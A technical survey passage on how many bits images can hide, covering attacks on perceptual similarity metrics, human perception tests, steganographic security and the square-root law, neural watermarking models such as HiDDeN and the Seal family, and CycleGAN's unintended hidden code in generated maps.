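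| Metric | Verdicts reversed by PGD | Verdicts reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

The successful PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet changed the images by a root-mean-square of only 1.3 steps, with an average PSNR of 46.8 dB. So the metric that best matched viewers' judgments of ordinary distortions was also one of the easiest to attack. Ghildyal and Liu judged the changes imperceptible by eye and did not test other viewers.

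Researchers distorted images by slightly moving their pixels, and kept 2,726 that fooled the similarity metric LPIPS. These images reversed 2% to 31% of other metrics' correct judgments, although the attack used no information about those metrics. Adding 20 rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD) raised the range to 10% to 43%.

Ghazanfari and colleagues responded by training LPIPS on attacked images. On patches distorted by neural networks, attacks of up to eight steps cut the original metric's agreement score with viewers from 83.5% to 70.0%. The same kind of attack cut the score of the retrained metric, R-LPIPS, from 83.0% to 75.2%. R-LPIPS also returned small distances for faint perturbations that ordinary LPIPS rated as large. R-LPIPS is therefore a better similarity metric, but a small distance still does not indicate how many bits a perturbation carries. A large LPIPS distance does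 not indicate this either, since an attacker can produce one with a single fixed pattern.

Metrics also fail in the opposite direction, giving good scores to marks that people can see. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standing problem in training watermarking networks. Designers usually penalise a network for mean squared error or LPIPS distance, but these penalties can be small even when the watermark is plainly visible, often as waves or blobs in flat areas. Mean squared error counts a change in a clear sky the same as an equal change in grass.

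Souček and colleagues therefore dropped both penalties. They trained the watermarking network against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell watermarked images from originals. They exaggerated the watermark before passing the image to the discriminator, which made the watermark easier to detect and so trained the watermarking network to hide it better. An image can still look natural and differ a lot from the original. To limit how far it differs, they also multiplied the watermark by a map that estimates how large a change people would miss at each pixel. The map's values are high along edges and low in smooth areas.

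### Testing the word "imperceptible" on people

Images perturbed under the same L-infinity limit can differ greatly in how visible the changes are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares ways of fooling AI models that answer questions about images. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attack methods, all with a limit of 16 steps per colour value. Asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered, they picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another, and only about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because all 40 images were perturbed and participants had to pick half, these figures rank the methods but are not detection rates.

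In a separate test with 25 altered and 25 clean images, participants identified 42% of the images altered by the least visible method at a limit of 16 steps. At a limit of 8 steps, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged more of the clean images.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a testable definition of imperceptibility. People rate how modified each image looks, and an attack counts as imperceptible if the average rating of its images differs from that of real photographs by no more than a small tolerance. The researchers collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people screened for colour-blindness. They tested six attacks that alter colours or use an image generator and have no limit on pixel changes, and none met this definition. Many earlier papers on such attacks had relied on automated metrics alone or had not evaluated image quality at all.

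People can also respond to a change without recognising it as one. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used a group of neural networks to compute adversarial perturbations and showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the perturbation in one version pushed the networks towards "cat" and the perturbation in the other pushed them towards "truck". Participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

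Participants made the choice that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials when no colour value changed by more than 2 steps. That is barely better than guessing, but with 389 participants it was statistically reliable. The effect grew as the researchers raised the limit to 16 steps. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations made the favoured choice 85.3% of the time at 2 steps.

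If errors are equally common in both directions, these percentages mean that a network's choice conveys 0.40 bits about which category the perturbation favoured, while a person's conveys about 0.001 bits. The same image therefore conveys over 300 times as much of this information to the network as to the person, even though its PSNR is the same for both.

Veerabadran and colleagues ran several versions of the experiment because each has a weakness. When people choose the more cat-like of two cat pictures, they may just prefer the sharper one. Comparing a perturbation with its mirror image keeps the size of the change equal, but viewers found the properly aligned version more distorted. The cat-or-truck question avoids both problems because the same pair of pictures must produce different answers to different questions, but the question is odd when the picture shows an omelette. People who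 were asked to name what was in a picture made few mistakes, even at 16 steps. The experiments measured whether perturbations influenced people, so they do not establish that nobody noticed them.

Some researchers doubt that people and networks respond to the same things. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. That explanation works less well for changes of 2 steps, because even an educated guess requires people to have picked up some of the signal.

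Stronger effects on people need larger changes. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and gave them nine animal categories to choose from. The alterations had an L2 norm of up to 30 on the 0-to-1 scale. Perturbations computed from an ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Under the same limit, perturbations computed from a network trained to resist adversarial attacks changed about 90% of the answers. They could also steer people to a chosen category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

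Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations low-norm, but people can still notice them. In their images of 150,528 colour values, a norm of 30 is a root-mean-square change of almost 20 steps, or a PSNR of about 22 dB. A perturbation that changes what people see in a picture is no longer a hidden signal, whatever its norm. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also found that common attacks can change what people see enough to make the picture's original label wrong.

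### Invisible to people but not to statistics

In July 2018 a General Electric employee emailed himself a picture of a sunset that contained 40 hidden Excel and MATLAB files. Vlasov (2019) reports in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* that the picture looked innocent to the naked eye and that the company's intrusion detection system did not flag it. A program designed to look for hidden messages might have caught it, because an invisible change may still leave a statistical trace.

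The simplest way to hide data in an image is to overwrite the last binary digit of each colour value. This can turn a 100 into a 101 or a 101 into a 100, but it never turns a 100 into a 99. A long random message therefore makes the two values in each pair, such as 100 and 101 or 102 and 103, about equally common. Ordinary photographs seldom have this pattern. A program can detect it by counting how often each value occurs, even though nobody would notice the difference by eye.

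Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave this kind of invisibility an exact definition. Alice sends Bob images, and a warden, Eve, tries to work out whether they contain hidden messages. Let $P_C$ be the probability distribution of ordinary images and $P_S$ the distribution of images with a message in them. Cachin measures the gap between the two with relative entropy, and calls the system ε-secure if

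$$D(P_C \Vert P_S) = \sum_c P_C(c)\,\log_2\frac{P_C(c)}{P_S(c)} \le \varepsilon$$

The gap is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case Eve can do no better than guess.

For larger gaps, the definition limits how well any detector can work. A detector processes an image into a yes or a no, and processing cannot increase the relative entropy between two distributions. So if Eve never accuses an innocent sender, she misses hidden messages with probability at least 2^−ε. At ε = 0.1 she must miss at least 93% of them, and at ε = 1 at least half. At ε = 10 the guarantee is almost useless, because she may miss as few as one in 1,024.

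One of Cachin's examples connects this to the room in an image. Suppose Alice always sends a random pick from a set of images that look the same, even when she has no message to hide. She can then use an encrypted message to pick the image, and Eve cannot detect any difference, because an encrypted message looks random. Alice could therefore use the whole room in perfect secrecy. But real photographs are not random picks from a ball around some ideal picture. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and camera noise and file compression leave regular patterns, which a hidden message can disturb.

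A similarity score can also be very high when a hidden message is easy to detect. Suppose every ordinary cover is a string of ones and zeros with an even number of ones, and Alice hides one bit by changing a single digit, which always leaves an odd number. For a long string, the mean squared error is close to zero and the PSNR is very high. Eve can still detect the message every time by counting the ones, and the relative entropy between the ordinary and altered strings is infinite.

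Detectability doesn't measure information either. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a mark is present from how much a decoder can recover from it. A watermark without a message can still be easy to detect. The paper also gives a parity scheme for two symbols that can carry a message undetected. Suppose the two symbols normally behave like independent coin tosses, and the sender makes them match for a 0 and differ for a 1. Each symbol on its own still looks like a fair coin toss, and if zeros and ones are equally common in the message, the pair still looks like two independent tosses. The receiver can read one bit from the pair by checking whether the symbols match.

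### The square-root law

Small statistical traces add up across an image. If an image consists of *n* independent parts and each contributes ε bits of relative entropy, Eve's chance of missing the message falls roughly as 2^−*n*ε. At a thousandth of a bit per colour value, the relative entropy of a 256×256 image totals 197 bits, and detection is practically certain. A sender who hides a fixed number of bits per value with even a slightly imperfect method will therefore be caught once the images are large enough.

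To stay hidden, the sender has to use fewer bits per value in larger images. Suppose hiding a message means changing *m* of the *n* values, and each change has a certain chance of producing an unusual value, such as one that doesn't fit its neighbours. The message then adds a number of unusual values proportional to *m*. But ordinary images contain unusual values too, and their number varies randomly by an amount proportional to √*n*. Eve cannot reliably notice the extra ones until *m* is comparable to √*n*.

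Relative entropy gives the same answer. When only a small fraction *m*/*n* of the values change, the relative entropy per value is proportional to the square of that fraction, so for the whole image

$$D \approx k \cdot n\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 = k\,\frac{m^2}{n}$$

where *k* depends on the type of image and the hiding method. To keep *D* constant, *m* must grow in proportion to √*n*.

This is the square-root law of steganography. A 4096×4096 image has 256 times as many values as a 256×256 image, and 256 times as much room at the same PSNR, but the longest message that can escape detection is only 16 times as long. Vlasov suggests that "bits per square root pixel" might be a more meaningful unit than bits per pixel. The length of a safe message in a particular image also depends on *k* and on how much risk the sender accepts.

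Researchers conjectured the law in 2006. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) then tested three hiding methods against four detection methods, using different image sizes and message lengths, and the results matched it closely. A year later, *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) gave a formal proof under three assumptions:

- The hiding method is imperfect, meaning that it does not reproduce the statistics of ordinary covers exactly. With a perfect method, the safe message length grows in proportion to *n*.
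- The cover is a stationary Markov chain, a sequence in which each value depends only on the one before it and the same statistical rules apply throughout.
- The changes are independent of one another.

Real photographs don't satisfy the assumption about covers, since the statistics of a sky differ from those of a lawn. The assumption that the method is imperfect is much safer, because a perfect method would require complete knowledge of how cameras and scenes produce images, which nobody has. In *The square root law of steganography*, Ker (2017) regards the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods.

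Vlasov later repeated the 2008 experiments on two large sets of JPEG images, using newer hiding methods, which concentrate their changes where they are hardest to detect, and newer detectors, which examine many more statistical features. She found that the law still held. Her results also fitted a suggestion that the safe length might grow as √*n* · log *n*. This is plausible because efficient codes also use the position of each change to carry information, as in the 80 dB example, where a change carried 13 bits. With √*n* changes at freely chosen positions, each one carries a number of bits proportional to log *n*.

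The exact rate of growth is less certain for methods that adapt to the image. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* examined a sender and a detector, each playing the best strategy against the other, and found that a generalised square-root law did not appear tight enough at realistic image sizes.

The law only restricts senders who must hide the message's existence from someone looking for it. A company that announces it watermarks its images can make the message as long as the limit on visible change and the expected noise allow.

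## Networks trained to write and read hidden messages

Petrov and colleagues wrote their code for grey images by hand. Most current watermarking systems instead use two neural networks that engineers train together, an encoder that writes a message into an image and a decoder that reads it. The encoder takes a cover image and a string of bits and adds a faint pattern, the residual, to the image. During training, a distortion step damages the marked image at random, for example by blurring or cropping it. The decoder receives only the damaged image and outputs one number for each bit. Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder makes few mistakes and the encoder changes the image little.

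### HiDDeN

*HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this design as a single system for steganography and watermarking. The idea came from adversarial perturbations. If a tiny change to an image can make a network misclassify it, a similar change should be able to carry useful information.

HiDDeN's encoder copies the whole message to every position in the image, so it can write any part of the message anywhere. The decoder's last stages compute one map for each of the *L* bits, average each map over the whole image, and pass the averages through a linear layer. Because of the averaging, the decoder can read images of any size, including crops. Training minimises

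$$\frac{\lVert M - M'\rVert_2^2}{L} + \lambda_I\,\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2^2}{n} + \lambda_G \log\bigl(1 - A(x')\bigr)$$

where *M* is the message, *M′* the decoder's output, and *n* the number of colour values. The first term penalises decoding errors and the second penalises changes to the cover. In the last term, *A*(*x′*) is the probability that a third network, a discriminator like Pixel Seal's, assigns to the image being an unmarked cover. Larger values of λ make the mark fainter and the decoding less reliable.

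JPEG compression was hard to include in training because it rounds its coefficients. Training has to calculate how a small change to the residual would affect the decoder's errors, but a small change to a coefficient usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the calculation returns zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained on substitutes that delete coefficients instead of rounding them. One keeps only the coefficients for the 25 coarsest of the 64 patterns in each brightness block and the 9 coarsest in each colour block. The other deletes coefficients at random, more often those that JPEG rounds most heavily. Networks trained on either substitute also withstood real JPEG compression.

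One version of HiDDeN recovered its message with high accuracy from a crop containing only 3.5% of the image, because the message is spread over the whole picture. The drawback is that a larger image holds more copies of the message rather than a longer message.

### Optimising one image against a fixed decoder

Another approach trains no encoder. The sender takes a decoder with fixed weights, calculates how each colour value in the cover image affects the decoding errors, shifts the values slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this until the decoder outputs the correct message. Attackers compute adversarial perturbations in much the same way. Payloads can be very large because the search can exploit the peculiarities of one cover and one decoder, but the basic procedure does nothing to help the message survive damage to the image.

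LISO, a related method, uses a trained network to choose each step of the search. According to Petrov and colleagues, it performs much worse after even mild compression. A variant built to survive JPEG carries about one bit per pixel, or at least 65,536 bits in a 256×256 image. However, its PSNR is only 19.7 dB, which means pixel values typically change by 26 on the 0–255 scale, and it withstands JPEG only at a quality of 80.

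Optimised images can be more durable if ordinary editing already has little effect on the fixed network's output. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods, includes one, SSL, that relies on a general-purpose vision network in this way. SSL's payload is only 32 bits.

### From accuracy to bits

Papers on watermarking networks usually report bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the decoder gets right. As in Shannon's example, this share overstates the information that arrives. If each bit is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a payload of *L* bits carries

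$$L\,\bigl(1 - h(p)\bigr), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is the capacity of *L* uses of Shannon's channel that flips binary symbols.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested Chunky Seal's 1,024-bit messages after JPEG compression at quality 75. On the worst group of images, 24 photographs of 768×512 pixels, the decoder got 78.9% of the bits right, or about 808 per image. But at an error rate of *p* = 0.211, the binary entropy *h*(*p*) is 0.743, so only about 263 bits of information remain.

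Recovering those bits requires an error-correcting code. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) point out in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* that with 256 bits and a bit accuracy of 99.7%, more than half of all messages still contain an error. By the formula, such a system carries about 248 bits, so a good code would give up only a small part of the payload. Short messages need extra margin, though. For the 263-bit example, a standard approximation gives about 190 bits if decoding may fail on one image in a thousand.

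Errors are not independent, because some images have many more than others. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, a faint setting of the 256-bit model Pixel Seal had 98.8% accuracy after the same compression. If errors were independent, fewer than 5% of images would have yielded a completely correct message, but 31.8% did. Averaging accuracy across images before converting it to bits can therefore mislead. Chunky Seal's accuracy over all 85 images was 93.4%, which converts to 665 bits. Converted separately, the 24 small photographs carry 263 bits each and the other 61 images roughly 950, for an average of about 755. A sender who can't predict which images will have the most errors still has to choose a code that works for them.

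### Video Seal, Pixel Seal and Chunky Seal

The Seal models from Meta follow HiDDeN's basic design with larger networks. Video Seal (2024) works on images and video, and its training distortions include video compression. Its first version hid 96-bit messages, and a later version hides 256 bits, as does Pixel Seal (2025).

Petrov and colleagues made Chunky Seal by scaling up Video Seal. The encoder grew from 11 million to 1,023 million weights and the decoder from 33 million to 774 million. They also let the encoder write into all three colour channels, whereas Video Seal changes only brightness. They did not tune the training settings, apart from limiting the size of each training step, which they found critical for stability.

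The table compares these models with a 48-bit HiDDeN on photographs from SA-1B, a large image collection. The quality scores and bit accuracies come from Petrov and colleagues, and the last three columns are calculated with the conversion above. The crop keeps 55% of each image's width and height.

| Model | Payload | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Bits, unaltered | Bits, JPEG quality 50 | Bits, cropped |
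|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 48 | 30.4 dB | 0.930 | 0.2021 | 29 | 28 | 1 |
| Video Seal | 96 | 53.2 dB | 0.9995 | 0.0028 | 82 | 75 | 5 |
| Video Seal | 256 | 44.4 dB | 0.996 | 0.0019 | 253 | 247 | 1 |
| Chunky Seal | 1,024 | 45.3 dB | 0.995 | 0.0085 | 997 | 900 | 450 |

Chunky Seal carries 1,024 bits to Video Seal's 256, with a slightly higher PSNR. Its LPIPS distance is small but more than four times as large as Video Seal's. These quality figures are computed metrics, not viewer ratings. The larger payload did not reduce durability in this test. After the crop, Chunky Seal retains hundreds of bits, while Video Seal retains almost none. After a 30-degree rotation, both recover bits no better than chance.

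### Independent benchmarks

Chunky Seal did less well in the 2026 benchmarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues required at least 95% bit accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 75, both overall and on the worst group of images, and Chunky Seal met neither requirement. Pixel Seal met both with a PSNR of 48.3 dB, and the researchers judged that it had the best balance of quality, durability, speed and cost.

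They suggest that small photographs are hard for most of these models because the networks were trained at 256×256 pixels and a small photograph has fewer pixels per bit. Petrov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they shrank images to about a third of their width and height, Chunky Seal's accuracy stayed at 99.75% on the large SA-1B photographs but fell to 94.7% on the smaller ones in the COCO collection.

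Abud and colleagues found that Chunky Seal's longer payload did not make it more robust than Pixel Seal or Video Seal. Their main measure of robustness is how often the decoded bits are close enough to a message the checker already has, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Each check gives only a yes or no, which is at most one bit, so this measure does not count how many bits get through.

A long message can pass such a check with many errors. For a false-match probability of at most one in a million, Kazempourradi and colleagues require 589 of Chunky Seal's 1,024 bits to match, or 57.5%, and 167 of Pixel Seal's 256, or 65.2%. At these thresholds, the conversion from accuracy to information gives about 17 bits for either model. Passing the check therefore shows that a small amount of information survived, regardless of the message's length. After JPEG compression, Chunky Seal passed on 94.1% of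 images but returned the full message correctly on only 3.5%.

### A test on one grey image

Even Chunky Seal uses only about 0.005 bits per value in a 256×256 image, although the calculated capacity at 42 dB is roughly three bits per value. Varied photographs, strict quality requirements and many possible distortions may make the real task much harder than the calculation allows for. Petrov and colleagues tested this by retraining Video Seal on a single plain grey image, with no distortions and with mean squared error as the only quality penalty.

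Training ran for 600 rounds of 1,000 batches, with 256 examples in each batch. Further runs used several learning rates, several weights for the quality penalty, and a smaller image of 32×32 pixels. Another version of the experiment replaced both networks with the simplest possible pair, a linear encoder and decoder. The encoder assigns one pattern to each bit and combines the patterns, adding those for 1s and subtracting those for 0s. For each bit, the decoder computes a weighted sum of all 196,608 colour values and reads the bit from the sign of that sum.

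| Design | Payload | Bit accuracy | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal, 256×256 | 512 bits | 100% | 51.5 dB |
| Video Seal, 256×256 | 1,024 bits | 89.6% | 40.1 dB |
| Video Seal, 32×32 | 512 bits | 100% | 41.7 dB |
| Linear pair, 256×256 | 1,024 bits | 100% | 44.3 dB |
| Linear pair, 256×256 | 2,048 bits | 100% | 40.4 dB |

Video Seal learned to carry 512 bits but failed at 1,024. The failed run's accuracy of 89.6% still converts to about 532 bits of information, so doubling the payload added only about 20 bits, while the PSNR fell by 11 dB.

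The linear pair carried 2,048 bits after only 50 rounds of training. In principle, a linear pair could carry one bit per colour value, because an image with 196,608 colour values has room for 196,608 patterns that do not interfere with one another.

The 32×32 image held as many bits as the 256×256 image, although it has 64 times fewer pixels. The larger image divides into 64 tiles of 32×32, and the 512-bit model can write a separate message into each, for a total of 64 × 512 = 32,768 bits with the PSNR still at 41.7 dB. Video Seal's networks could therefore write far more into the larger image than they learned to when processing it whole. The handcrafted code holds 456,509 bits, so even the tiled version is well short of what is possible.

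Tiling works here because nothing moves or damages the image. If someone cropped it, the decoder could no longer locate each tile, and any message in a missing tile would be lost. The test rules out the variety of photographs and the distortions as the only causes of the shortfall, but it does not show that 32,768 bits would survive ordinary handling.

### Two explanations for the shortfall

Petrov and colleagues attribute the gap between current performance and the theoretical limits to the networks' architecture. The encoder and decoder together must reproduce the input bits exactly, and earlier research found that neural networks have surprising difficulty learning to copy their input. Larger networks such as Chunky Seal do better, but the researchers think getting near the limits will take new architectures and training methods.

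Gesny and Giboulot give a more specific diagnosis. They examined the numbers that the decoders of Pixel Seal, Video Seal and another model, TrustMark, produce just before deciding on each bit. For a 1, the number typically lies near some value ρ, and for a 0 near −ρ, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ around it. Each message bit thus has its own noisy channel, and the channels run in parallel. The decoder keeps only the sign, so it makes an error with probability Φ(−ρ/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The capacity of one channel is

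$$C = 1 - h\bigl(\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)\bigr)$$

This cannot exceed one bit, however weak the noise. For Pixel Seal on unaltered images, ρ/σ is 3.07, and the formula predicts 0.99 bits per channel, against a measured 0.96. After JPEG compression at quality 50, it predicts 0.90, against a measured 0.88. Across all three models and five conditions, the predictions are within 0.1 bits of the measurements.

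Keeping only the sign also discards the decoder's confidence. Doubling an image's contrast lowers Video Seal's ρ/σ to 1.03. The signs then carry about 0.39 bits per channel by the formula, while the full numbers would carry about 0.5.

Before its final step, Pixel Seal's decoder summarises the image as 768 numbers, but these vary in only about 256 independent ways, one for each message bit. The remaining variation is redundant or too weak to be useful.

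Their redesign, SNW, keeps Pixel Seal's architecture except for the decoder's final layer. The encoder receives 768 numbers instead of bits, and these represent a direction in 768-dimensional space. Training rewards the decoder for recovering that direction and penalises it when unrelated messages or images give similar outputs, which forces it to use all 768 dimensions. The sender can then write one bit along each dimension.

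Gesny and Giboulot announce a maximum of 656 bits, against 256 for earlier models. The 256 is a payload, though, not an achieved rate. Their detailed results convert every model's accuracy into bits, using 1,000 photographs and a fixed PSNR of 48 dB:

| Alteration | Video Seal | Pixel Seal | SNW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 241 | 686 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 209 | 224 | 643 |
| Contrast doubled | 138 | 182 | 395 |
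| Rotation by 90° | 210 | 221 | 487 |
| Crop to 70% | 100 | 216 | 436 |
| Crop to 50% | 5 | 144 | 102 |

SNW carries nearly three times as much information as Pixel Seal on unaltered images, but its LPIPS distance is somewhat larger (0.0047 against 0.0034). Pixel Seal does better only after the most severe crop.

These results suggest that unused dimensions explain the low capacity much better than the limit of one bit per channel does. SNW also used binary symbols in this comparison, and each of its channels carried slightly less than one of Pixel Seal's, so its whole gain came from having three times as many channels. Removing the one-bit limit would help less. With Pixel Seal's noise on unaltered images, Shannon's formula ½ log₂(1 + ρ²/σ²) allows 1.7 bits per channel, or about 430 bits in total instead of 253. Neither change brings the total close to the hundreds of thousands of bits the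 image can hold.

The length of the decoder's list may also explain the results of the grey-image test. The last stage of Video Seal's decoder also has 768 numbers, whatever the size of the image. That would fit its success at 512 bits, its failure at 1,024, and the lack of benefit from a larger image. Tiling gives every tile its own list, the linear pair has no such bottleneck, and Chunky Seal's last stage has 2,048 numbers. The list's length is not a strict limit, because 768 numbers can in principle carry more than 768 bits. Repeating the grey-image test with only the list lengthened would show how much the length matters.

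The rate a trained system achieves is a lower limit on what networks can carry. Pixel Seal carried 241 bits, close to the maximum for its 256-bit payload. After Gesny and Giboulot changed the training, almost the same network carried 686 bits at the same PSNR.

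## How CycleGAN came to hide photographs inside maps

Unlike HiDDeN and its successors, which were built to carry messages, CycleGAN learned to hide information in images without anyone intending it. CycleGAN converts images from one style to another. Zhu, Park and colleagues (a different Zhu from the one behind HiDDeN) introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) and used it to turn horses into zebras, photographs into Monet paintings, and aerial photographs into street maps. The maps turned out to contain hidden information about the aerial photographs.

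### Translation without matching pairs

Earlier image-translation systems learned from matched pairs, such as an aerial photograph and a map of the same place. Pairs are expensive to collect, and they don't exist for some tasks, like turning horses into zebras in photographs. CycleGAN needs only two collections of images, one of each kind, with no matching between them.

CycleGAN trains two translators together. *F* turns a photograph *x* into a map, and *G* turns a map *y* into a photograph. Photographs and maps each have a discriminator, which learns to distinguish genuine images from translated ones using overlapping patches of 70×70 pixels. Training pushes each translator to produce images that the corresponding discriminator classifies as genuine.

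The discriminators do not tie a map to the photograph it came from. *F* could turn a harbour into a convincing map of a car park, and the discriminator would accept it, because it checks only whether the output looks like a map. Zhu, Park and colleagues therefore borrowed a check that human translators use. If you translate a sentence from English into French and back again, you should get the original sentence. The cycle-consistency loss applies the same test to images:

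$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\lVert F(G(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

The L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between colour values, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a collection. The first term measures the error after a round trip from photograph to map to photograph, and the second measures the error after a trip from map to photograph to map. Training the translators minimises ten times this loss plus the two penalties from the discriminators.

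Zhu, Park and colleagues point out that the two translators together form an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after passing it through an intermediate form. In many autoencoders the intermediate form is much smaller than the input, so the network must discard most of the detail. In CycleGAN it is another full-size image. At 256×256 pixels, the map has 196,608 colour values, as many as the photograph, and the main restriction on them is that the image must pass as a map.

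### One map, many photographs

The cycle-consistency loss assumes that photographs and maps correspond one to one, but aerial photographs and street maps do not. A street map shows roads and the outlines of buildings, but not the colour of the roofs or the position of each tree. Photographs that differ only in such details have the same correct map, so nobody could tell from the map alone which photograph it came from.

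The loss still penalises every wrong colour value. Suppose that roofs in the collection are equally often dark, medium and light, with values of 50, 130 and 210. If the map doesn't show a roof's shade, *G* does best by painting every roof 130, which is wrong by 53 on average. A signal of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per roof would remove that error. An aerial photograph contains many such details, and training penalises losing any of them.

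An ordinary-looking map has plenty of room for a hidden photograph. Even a pure black 256×256 image can hold about 406,000 bits at a PSNR of 42 dB. The compression network that Petrov and colleagues used stores a picture of that size in 10,240 bits, less than 3% of that capacity.

### What the maps contained

For *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They first noticed the hidden signal when they gave the model a new photograph that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey in the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the photograph that *G* reconstructed from the map. *G* could not have memorised them, because the photograph was not in the training set, so the information must have come through the map. The same thing happened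 with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with models trained on other kinds of images.

"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" looked for the signal using adaptive histogram equalisation, which strengthens the contrast around each pixel. Areas of the generated map that had looked empty contained fine variation. A genuine map treated the same way did not show this extra pattern. The comparison doesn't prove that the pattern carried the missing detail, since generated images can contain meaningless texture, but it did show where to look for that detail.

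Chu and colleagues then damaged the maps and measured how far the reconstructed photographs changed. For random noise *z*, their measure was

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\lVert G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x))\rVert_1$$

averaged over 50 photographs. With independent noise on each pixel, *V* came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three steps. Noise of that strength gives a PSNR of roughly 38.6 dB. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

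Smooth noise did far less damage, and *V* dropped to its minimum when the noise varied over distances of about two pixels or more. The researchers concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in a faint, very finely detailed signal. However, faint smooth noise leaves the outlines of streets and buildings intact, so *G* may have been using those as well.

The collapse at three steps shows that this code was fragile, but a better code could have survived the same noise. If the hidden signal had a root-mean-square size of one step, Costa's formula would still allow about 0.076 bits per value, or 15,000 bits in a 256×256 image. HiDDeN's training damages its images, which rewards redundancy. CycleGAN's training passed every map to *G* undamaged, so it did not penalize a code that failed under the slightest noise.

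Two edited trees revealed something about how the code worked. Chu and colleagues took a photograph of a grass field and made two altered copies, each with a tree added in a different place. They translated all three pictures into maps and subtracted the original map from each of the other two, which gave two faint patterns, Δ′ and Δ″. When they added both patterns to the original map, *G* produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. For small changes, this is what a linear approximation predicts:

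$$G(F(x) + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx G(F(x)) + dG\,\Delta' + dG\,\Delta''$$

where *dG* describes how *G*'s output responds to small changes near this particular map. As a further check, the researchers scaled each pattern up and down, and the output changed almost in proportion. The linear encoder and decoder that Petrov and colleagues tested on a grey image work on the same principle.

CycleGAN's pattern for one tree extended far beyond the place where the tree stood, although *G* still drew the tree when the researchers masked out the distant part. Adding the pattern to a completely different map did not always produce a tree, and sometimes produced artefacts. The pattern's effect therefore depended on the map that contained it, which fits the formula because *dG* changes from one map to another.

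In the last experiment, the researchers made the hidden signal themselves, without *F*. They picked a target photograph *x*\* and an unrelated map, then repeatedly adjusted the map's colour values to bring *G*'s output closer to the target:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \lVert G(y) - x^*\rVert$$

The resulting map looked the same as the map they started with, but *G* turned it into the target photograph. They show this for one photograph and two starting maps, and report that it works from virtually any map. The procedure is the same as optimising an image against a fixed watermark decoder, except that *G*'s designers did not build it as a decoder.

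### An attack on a cooperating receiver

The target experiment is an adversarial attack on *G*, and Chu and colleagues noticed that its formula closely resembles the cycle-consistency loss. An attacker changes a map $y$ to make $\lVert G(y) - x^*\rVert$ small for one chosen photograph $x^*$, while training changes the weights of *F* to make $\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert$ small for every photograph $x$ in the collection. They interpret CycleGAN's training as a continual attack on *G*, in which *F* generates the adversarial maps.

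This also explains how two networks could arrive at a shared code that nobody designed. At each training step, the computer calculates how slightly changing each value of the map would alter the error in the reconstructed photograph, then adjusts *F* to reduce that error. If making one grey pixel half a step darker would bring back a dot on a roof, the computer adjusts *F*'s weights towards making that pixel darker. An attacker with full access to *G* would use the same calculation to decide how to alter the map.

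An ordinary attack leaves the target network's weights fixed, but here the same training step also adjusts *G* to respond more usefully to the faint patterns that *F* produces. Chu and colleagues describe this as cooperation. When they repeated the target experiment at different stages of training, they found that later in training, a smaller change to a map was enough to make it produce a convincing version of the chosen photograph. By contrast, earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another type of image-generating network, had required noticeable changes to the input.

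The shrinking perturbation is good evidence that *G* became more sensitive, but it doesn't show why. A translator trained without the cycle-consistency loss might also become more sensitive over time, and the study didn't test one. The roof dots and the trees make cooperation between *F* and *G* the more likely explanation, because sensitivity alone would not turn *F*'s faint patterns into the correct details.

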